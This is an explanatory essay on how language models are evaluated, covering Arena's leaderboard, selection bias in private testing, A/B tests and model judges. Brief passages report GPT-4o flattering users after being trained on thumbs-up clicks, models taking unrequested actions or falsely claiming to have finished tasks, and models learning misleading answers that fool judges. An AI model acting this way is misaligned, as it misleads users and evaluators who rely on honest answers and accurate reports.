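Arena is a website where anyone can compare language models. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the votes into a score for each model and publishes a ranking. University researchers launched the site in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and then Arena.

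The site has grown quickly. In its May 2025 rules, LMArena (2025) reported over 3 million votes on more than 400 models. Arena's *$100M in eight months*, a company post from June 2026, reports over 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and more than 10 million visitors a month. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so voters may not be typical of the site's users. In October 2026 investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

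Live voting seems to provide both held-out prompts and separate annotators automatically. A prompt that someone makes up today can't be in a training set that a developer finished last month. The voters judge answers to their own prompts, and the developer didn't hire them, screen them or give them guidelines. LMArena makes the first argument itself, pointing out that models may have trained on the questions in fixed benchmarks. It adds that an open site should attract people who resemble language model users in general.

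All this works only if the prompts really are new and developers can't learn the voters' tastes in advance. Neither is guaranteed.

### Are the prompts new?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed audit of the site. It combines data on about 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its competitors. They disclose this interest in the outcome.

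To find repeated prompts, researchers examined 197,217 single-prompt conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by about 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. About 7.3% of December's prompts also appeared word for word in January, or 9% when counting prompts with nearly the same meaning.

Many of the repeats are probably greetings and popular riddles, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". LMArena removed the most frequent prompts as a safeguard, so some repeats may not have affected the scores. But if 9% of next month's prompts were familiar to a developer, and that familiarity added 20 percentage points to its model's win rate on them, the model's overall win rate would rise by 1.8 percentage points, or about 13 Elo points between evenly matched models. This could move a model past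 a close rival but not take a weak model to the top.

The prompts also come from a particular group of people. Singh and colleagues describe Arena's users as leaning towards software developers, and cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Prompts couldn't exceed 12,000 characters, which ruled out many requests about long documents.

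The public's prompts also change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. This keeps the test up to date but makes old and new scores harder to compare. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths depended on the type of task. Model D usually lost to model B on the first type and usually beat it on the second. When D was removed from the site before the mix of tasks shifted toward the second type, its early losses still counted but it could not gain later wins. The final ranking of the four models was completely different from the ranking when D stayed.

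This matters because most models on the site stop competing. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models as silently retired, meaning they averaged ten or fewer comparisons over about seven weeks in spring 2025. Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Retirement was modestly more common among models that anyone can download (88% or 89%) than among closed ones (80%).

### Private variants before Llama 4

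Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. To find out how many did, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. Twenty-seven gave answers that identified them as Meta's, such as "Llama, trained by Meta." Google had ten and Amazon seven. Meta's total was 43 when Arena's separate ranking for models that can interpret images was included.

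These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves. Several of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them by name. Another 14 models gave no usable answer. But dozens of models consistently named Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, which is good evidence that Meta was testing many variants.

Llama 4 then caused a scandal for a related reason. Willison (2025) recounts in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the version that did so well on the leaderboard wasn't the one Meta released to the public. People who chose Llama 4 because of its rank got a different model from the one voters had liked.

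Private tests also give developers data, because a developer that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI's received 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights but restrictive licences received a combined 29.7%.

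Some of this inequality comes from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of the sampled comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. The estimated shares of all data are better evidence, because the daily samples contained only about 100 to 200 comparisons and a one-day peak is a poor guide to the average.

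### What Arena data is worth in training

Singh and colleagues tested whether this data helps by fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times for the same number of steps, changing only the mixture of examples. The share of examples from Arena was 0% in the first mixture, 30% in the second and 70% in the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

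The researchers tested each model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the baseline. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

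The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, which took the model from about 205 Elo points behind the baseline to level with it. With 500 prompts, the margin of error on each win rate is only about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the increase. The researchers did not try to find the best mixture, and large developers probably have much more Arena data than they did.

Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains are specific to Arena. But MMLU is multiple choice, and a model could become much better at writing helpful answers without becoming better at picking the right option. A better control would have been a set of open-ended prompts from another source, such as a company's own customers. If the win rate had risen on those prompts too, that would have suggested the Arena examples were good training data in general.

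A model that has learned what Arena's visitors ask and like deserves its rank as evidence about those visitors, but not about everybody else.

### How much does picking the best variant help?

A developer that tests many variants and releases the highest scorer benefits from luck, even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is the true value plus a random error. If F(x) is the chance that one error is below x, the chance that all N errors are below x is F(x)^N. With ten variants and x equal to 1.5 standard errors, that chance is 0.933^10, or 50%. So the highest of ten scores will be more than 1.5 standard errors too high about half the time.

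On average, the best score is about 1.5 standard errors too high with ten variants and 2.0 with 27. Singh and colleagues put the standard error at roughly 347/√n Elo points for a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents. The table shows the resulting errors in points.

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 17 too high | 22 too high |
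| 3,000 | 6.3 | 10 too high | 13 too high |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 5 too high | 7 too high |

A 13-point lead corresponds to a win rate of just under 52%, and neighbouring models on the leaderboard are often separated by gaps this small. Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena's image ranking. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of around 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not surprising. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

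Real variants differ in their true scores, so luck explains only part of the winner's lead. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The winner's measured score will be about 42 points above the average variant's true score. Luck accounts for only about 4 of those points, because it contributes 9% of the variance in the measured scores. The other 38 reflect a real preference for this variant among Arena's voters.

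Singh and colleagues call the whole increase selection bias, which is misleading because the luck and the real advantage need different remedies. Scoring the released model again removes the luck if Arena uses only votes cast after the choice, tests exactly the same model, and doesn't let the developer choose again after seeing the new score. If Arena instead adds 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones, 60% of the error from luck remains. Fresh votes won't remove the 38 points that come from the real advantage, however many Arena collects.

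This can still be unfair to a rival that submitted only one variant. A developer whose models are slightly worse on average can finish ahead because it had 27 chances to find one that voters like. Whether this should matter to readers of the leaderboard depends on why voters like that model.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of the main findings.

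It objects that the figure of under 9% for open models leaves out models such as Llama and Gemma, and puts the correct share at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues put the share of fully open-source models at 8.9% and that of other downloadable models at 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

LMArena also rejects the claim that private testing can add 100 points, because that number came from a simulation in which the researchers chose how much the variants differed. This is a fair criticism, and the paper's figures are also inconsistent. A summary box gives about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 for twenty. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

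The two sides' estimates for identical variants are closer than they appear. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points, but their approximation is too high for groups of this size. The exact average is about 14 points, or about 12 if 30% of votes were ties, because ties reduce the random error.

LMArena points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so their scores don't really differ. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores gains an advantage from the noise.

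LMArena says the 112% gain applies to ArenaHard, which has a fixed set of prompts and a model as judge, and not to Arena's human voters. This objection is also fair, because the experiment shows that Arena data can help a lot on Arena-like prompts, but not how many places a model would climb on the leaderboard.

LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Cohere submitted private variants as experiments for the study and had submitted none before. LMArena also says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised that a future version of the policy would explicitly allow several variants per developer,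 so smaller developers could easily have missed this option. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs.

The unequal exposure was deliberate, according to LMArena, which showed the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable.

LMArena argues that private testing is good because any substantial gain must come from a better model, and a benchmark should help developers find the version that people prefer. This argument has some merit. If millions of people prefer one variant, a developer would be foolish to ignore them, and customers may benefit from the choice.

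The argument assumes that whatever wins votes also makes a model better. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well on Arena. Suppose that, in the earlier example, half of the variance in the variants' true scores comes from how well they suit such tastes and half from their quality. Then about 19 of the 38 real points come from features that other readers may not care about. Testing more variants increases both the gain from these features and the gain from quality, and nobody can tell from the votes how large each one is.

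Willison also complains that Arena's first public response didn't address the hidden scores. He suggests a footnote for each leading model, listing how many variants the developer tested and how they all scored. With 27 variants, for example, readers could be fairly confident in the whole family of models if all of them scored highly, but would have reason to be suspicious if 26 did badly.

### Do the current rules fix this?

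Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the rules as of April 30, 2026. Arena tests an unreleased model under a code name until the model has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it, and then gives the developer the results privately. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can no longer stop the test or keep the score secret.

| Objection | Rule in April 2026 | Does it meet the objection? |
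|---|---|---|
| The winning variant was lucky | The score is preliminary until the released model has enough fresh votes | Mostly |
| The public gets a different model | For scores published before release, the developer must confirm in writing that the models are identical, and Arena removes any that differ | Yes |
| Some developers test many variants | All developers may test several, with no fixed limit | Only the unequal permission |
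| Private scores stay hidden | Arena publishes scores only for publicly available models | No |
| Models disappear without notice | Arena keeps a public list of retired models | Yes |
| Large developers get more data | Arena shares conversations from private tests with the developers | No |

The rule on preliminary scores has become stricter and now covers any model that Arena tested before release. In May 2025, it applied only if a developer had tested more than ten variants at the same time, and it required 2,000 fresh votes. The current rules don't specify how many fresh votes are enough, or whether votes from before the release still count towards the final score. Whether those earlier votes count determines how much of the luck remains.

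Arena says it generally gives public models equal chances of appearing, but shows new and leading ones more often. It says it reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the scores. Reweighting can correct for unequal numbers of comparisons, but it doesn't give the developers of less popular models any more data.

Data sharing is the biggest remaining problem. Arena shares conversations from private tests to help developers improve their models. The 2025 rules mentioned samples of up to 20% of the votes, while the 2026 rules set no limit. A developer can therefore learn from this month's prompts and reactions, then have its model judged by many of the same visitors next month, as if InstructGPT's test set had included customers from its training set.

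Arena could largely fix this by permanently assigning each regular visitor to one of two groups, sharing conversations only from the first, and calculating public scores only from the second. Developers that run their own models would still see every prompt, so they would have to agree not to train on prompts from the second group. This split would keep any one person's votes from being used for both training and scoring, though visitors without accounts would be hard to track and both groups would still reflect the tastes of the people who use Arena.

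Arena also has a financial reason to keep developers happy. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), it makes its money by selling AI developers and other companies detailed analyses based on its users' judgments, and by June 2026 it was earning at a rate of $100 million a year. This is a good reason to publish as much as possible about private tests, though it doesn't show that Arena favours its customers.

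Votes also can't easily reveal some serious faults. IT之家 reports that Arena has added a ranking for whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. A visitor who believes the task is finished might well vote for the model that falsely said so.

An alternative is to rank models by how much paying customers use them. Willison describes a suggestion by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to do this with OpenRouter, a service that lets companies switch easily between models. These customers have real tasks and a reason to choose carefully. But usage also reflects price, and one very large customer could change the ranking by switching models.

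### Tests on a developer's own users

Developers with popular products can test models on their own users, who send the kinds of request the developer cares about. In an A/B test, a random group of users gets the new model and the rest keep the old one. The developer then compares how the groups behave, such as how often people click thumbs-up or come back the next day. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, and the developer doesn't have to guess whether hired annotators resemble customers.

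OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how relying on votes from the public can fail. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. That May, OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

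In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for flattery, and it launched the model because of the positive A/B results.

This is the same problem as reusing annotators, but with customers instead of contractors. Testing only on users whose clicks OpenAI hadn't trained on might not have helped, because those users could easily like agreement just as much. People may also enjoy flattering answers at first but tire of them later, or act on bad advice weeks after the test ends.

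xAI used direct comparisons when it introduced Grok 4.1 in November 2025. Over two weeks it moved a growing share of its traffic to early versions of the model and ran blind comparisons on users' live requests. Users preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous model 64.78% of the time, a lead of about 106 Elo points. The second decimal place would mean something only with tens of millions of independent comparisons.

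Like the GPT-4o test, this one measures what users liked when they saw the answers. How to read the result also depends on whether those users' earlier feedback had helped train Grok 4.1. A developer can settle that question by never training on feedback from a small random group of users, perhaps 2%. If a new model does clearly better with everyone else than with this group, it has probably learned the preferences of particular people. Even if it does equally well with both, the developer still needs a separate test for flattery and false claims.

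## Can a model judge replace separate annotators?

Many published win rates now come from model judges instead of people. Model judges are fast and can be very cheap. *SAGE* (2026), which describes an evaluation system for search results, estimates that a human judge costs at least 154 times as much as a small model trained to imitate a larger one. The larger model cost 92 times as much as the small one, so it saved only about 40% compared with the lowest estimate for a human judge.

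AlpacaEval and ArenaHard each use a fixed set of prompts, and a model judge compares each new model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. Developers who use the same judge and baseline can compare their scores without hiring annotators. But the prompts are public, so developers can train on them or on similar requests from Arena's users.

### The same model on both sides

A model judge isn't separate from the training data if it, or another model in its family, wrote the example answers or labelled the preferences. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), model judges have become integral to training reward models, so this overlap is easy to create.

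*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), for example, used GPT-4.1 both to rank the answers that formed its preference data and to score the trained models' win rates. This is like having the contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data also judge InstructGPT. The paper's main finding, that RLHF can amplify a bias hidden in good answers, doesn't depend on the win rates. The paper also found good agreement between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but agreement between two models doesn't show what people would have preferred.

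Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such overlap in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. Neither model had earlier instruction training that might have contained another model's answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then each judged the resulting "students" against one another on ArenaHard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

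Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's 60% is a fifth, or 20%, higher than that. Li and colleagues calculate this excess for both students and average the two, which gives a leakage score of 20% here. If each judge's win rates for the two students add up to 100%, the gap between the judges in percentage points can't be larger than the score.

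For Mistral, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but all the large scores involve Gemini, so the effect may be partly due to Gemini having unusual preferences. The main experiment also had no human judgments, so it doesn't show which judge was closer to people's preferences.

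The researchers then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers, using the Mistral student models and the GPT-4o and Gemini families.

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

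Using a different model from the same family therefore helps, but a developer also needs to know where the training answers came from. A model trained on GPT-4o's answers can pass on GPT-4o's habits even if its name suggests no connection. Mixing in other data reduced the score roughly in proportion, with no safe threshold.

When the judges only labelled preferences between existing answers, the score was 5.2%, perhaps because choosing an answer reveals less about a judge than writing one. But this figure comes from one pair of judges and one training method, and reinforcement learning against a reward model might make the effect larger.

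The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers. But a small classifier was right 82% of the time about which of the three students had written an answer, so the students had picked up distinctive habits. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had a similar effect.

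### Does the problem persist in newer work?

None of the most relevant 2026 studies repeats this experiment exactly, but *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour their own model family. It used four families of open models from 2024, and no judge scored its own answers. Differences in answer quality distort the obvious measure of bias, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure, Qwen looked biased by 16 points and Yi not at all, largely because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

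Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' support for the same model family's answers. Judges gave their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 points more support than the other judges did. The average, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval 2.0 top ten that they examined. Adjusting for people's choices on a subset of the comparisons didn't reduce the effect. Familiarity may explain much of it, since text from a judge's own family was more predictable to that judge.

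The order of the answers was a bigger problem. These judges changed their choice 55% of the time when the researchers swapped the two answers. Random guessing would change it only 50% of the time, so some judges must have been choosing by position. Evaluators can show each pair in both orders and count contradictory choices as ties, but this also discards any real preference on those pairs.

Other researchers found no favouritism in some tests. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared three answer-writing models and found no significant family effect after adjusting for human scores and the scores of unrelated judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models make selections instead of writing text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection, but labels alone brought it back.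 Selections contain no writing style, so style could still cause the bias in other tasks. Evaluators should hide the models' names from model judges, as they do for human judges.

The most direct remedy is to supervise training with one judge and evaluate with another, as *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) did for a ranking system. Under the independent judge, a smaller system scored 0.771 out of 1, while the larger system that had taught it scored 0.577. The researchers suspect that the larger system had learned quirks of the training judge. Their task was ranking, not conversation, and they acknowledge that the two judges may still have learned from similar text.

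Correcting the judge is another option. Li and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 as the judge, on human-labelled comparisons involving its students. They measured how much more often it wrongly favoured its students than their opponents. Adjusting its scores using a separate set of comparisons cut this difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points, while changing its instructions to counter the bias didn't help. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a correction that handles many biases at once, including favouritism towards a model family, and reports more accurate judgments.

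Separate judges can still share weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained with reasoning judges learned to write misleading answers that also scored highly on ArenaHard.

### The alternative annotator test

Before replacing human annotators with a model judge, a developer can check whether the model represents a group of annotators about as well as a member of that group does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a procedure for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*.

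1. At least three people and the model judge the same 50 to 100 items, which takes roughly 150 to 300 human judgments.
2. The evaluator leaves out one person and checks, on each item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining people.
3. The evaluator calculates how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Equal results count for both.
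4. A statistical test checks whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost.
5. The evaluator repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for ordinary crowdworkers. Suppose the model agrees better with the other annotators on 12 of 100 items, the person does on 18, and they do equally well on 70. The model then does at least as well as the person on 82% of items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 88%. The model succeeds with an ε of 0.2 (p is about 0.006) but not with an ε of 0.1. A model can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than a person, on the grounds that its lower cost makes up for the difference. The test is also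 most lenient when the model is compared with experts, whose time costs the most.

Passing the test supports using the model for the same task instead of recruiting another person from the same group. It doesn't show that the group's judgments are right. If the annotators also supplied the training data, a model judge could pass by copying the habits that separate annotators are meant to expose, so the test needs annotators who didn't supply that data. The items should also include answers from the model under evaluation, because a judge may score unrelated models fairly and still favour a model trained on its outputs.

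None of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tried on MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot conversations, passed their test for replacing human annotators. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority choice 68% of the time. But each item had only about two human judgments, so leaving out one person usually left just one other to compare with. The models are also old now.

*AltRA-Test*, the follow-up by Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), works when different people judge different items. It repeatedly draws three human judgments per item, replaces one with the model's, and tests whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. Across 18 models and 20 data sets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases, and in 95 when each model had its best instructions. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

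On MultiPref, the data set of chatbot comparisons, replacing one annotator with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a judge shares with the annotators. A model can also pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators. On a data set about the safety of conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

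### Models and people on the same comparisons

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* directly compares model judges with human annotators on a small scale. In its check of a model before and after reinforcement learning, four model judges assessed the same 150 pairs of answers as the three annotators. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts.

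| Judge | Trained model wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate, ties as half | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of model judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 75% | 83% |
| First annotator | 51.3% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 71% | 84% |
| Second annotator | 54.7% | 34.0% | 11.3% | 72% | 83% |
| Third annotator | 45.3% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 69% | 85% |
| Majority of annotators | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% | 71% | 85% |

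The model judges' win rate is about 13 points higher than the people's, mostly because of ties. Counting ties as half a win reduces the difference to four points, and excluding them makes the people's win rate slightly higher. People could declare a tie after seeing a pair once, while the model judges saw each pair in both orders and contradictory choices became ties. With 150 prompts, the win rate from each group's majority vote has a margin of error of at least five points, so the remaining difference could be due to chance.

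Two of the four judges were related to models used in training. GPT-5 had written the scoring criteria and a smaller Qwen3.5 model had applied them, while GPT-5.5 and a larger Qwen3.5 model were among the judges. GPT-5.5 chose the trained model on 90 prompts and the larger Qwen3.5 model on 93, compared with 88 for Claude and 85 for GLM. Leakage would produce this pattern, but the differences are only a few prompts. The totals also don't show how often models and people chose the same answer to the same prompt.

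### When is a model judge enough?

Model judges often agree with people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that strong judges agree with people over 80% of the time. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time, although the two studies used different comparisons. ArenaHard's ranking of models correlates at about 0.97 with Arena's ranking on hard prompts, according to figures that Li and colleagues cite. But the correlation across many models can be high even when one model's score is inflated. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that overall agreement with people can hide a judge's quirks.

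Those quirks matter because a single judge's errors don't average out. In the earlier example, an individual annotator's taste typically differed from the average person's by 10 points. If a model judge's taste differs by as much, a 70% win rate has a margin of about ±20 points as an estimate of what people prefer, however many prompts the model judges. A judge that has learned from many people may be closer to the average, but the developer has to check that it is.

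A developer can also repeat a test with the same model judge and instructions, which is harder with a changing team of people. This works only while the judge remains available. Li and colleagues had to switch to Gemini 2.0 for a later experiment because Google had withdrawn Gemini 1.5.

Combining human annotators with a model judge may save only a modest amount of human work. Suppose a model judge gives a new model a 75% win rate on 5,000 prompts. On a random 300 of those prompts, human annotators give it 69% and the model judge gives it 74%. Subtracting the five-point difference from 75% gives a corrected win rate of 70%. If the annotators and the model judge agree on 80% of the 300 prompts and there are no ties, the margin of error is about ±5 points, no better than with the 300 human judgments alone. A more efficient weighting would reduce it to about ±4.5 points, the same as if people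 had judged 400 prompts.

The evidence supports using model judges during development to compare versions, catch large drops in quality and choose which models people should test. Their speed is most useful for these tasks, and a later human evaluation can catch their mistakes. Before publishing a claim that people prefer the new model, a developer should still have held-out annotators judge at least a few hundred prompts, especially if the lead is small or the model judge is related to the training data.
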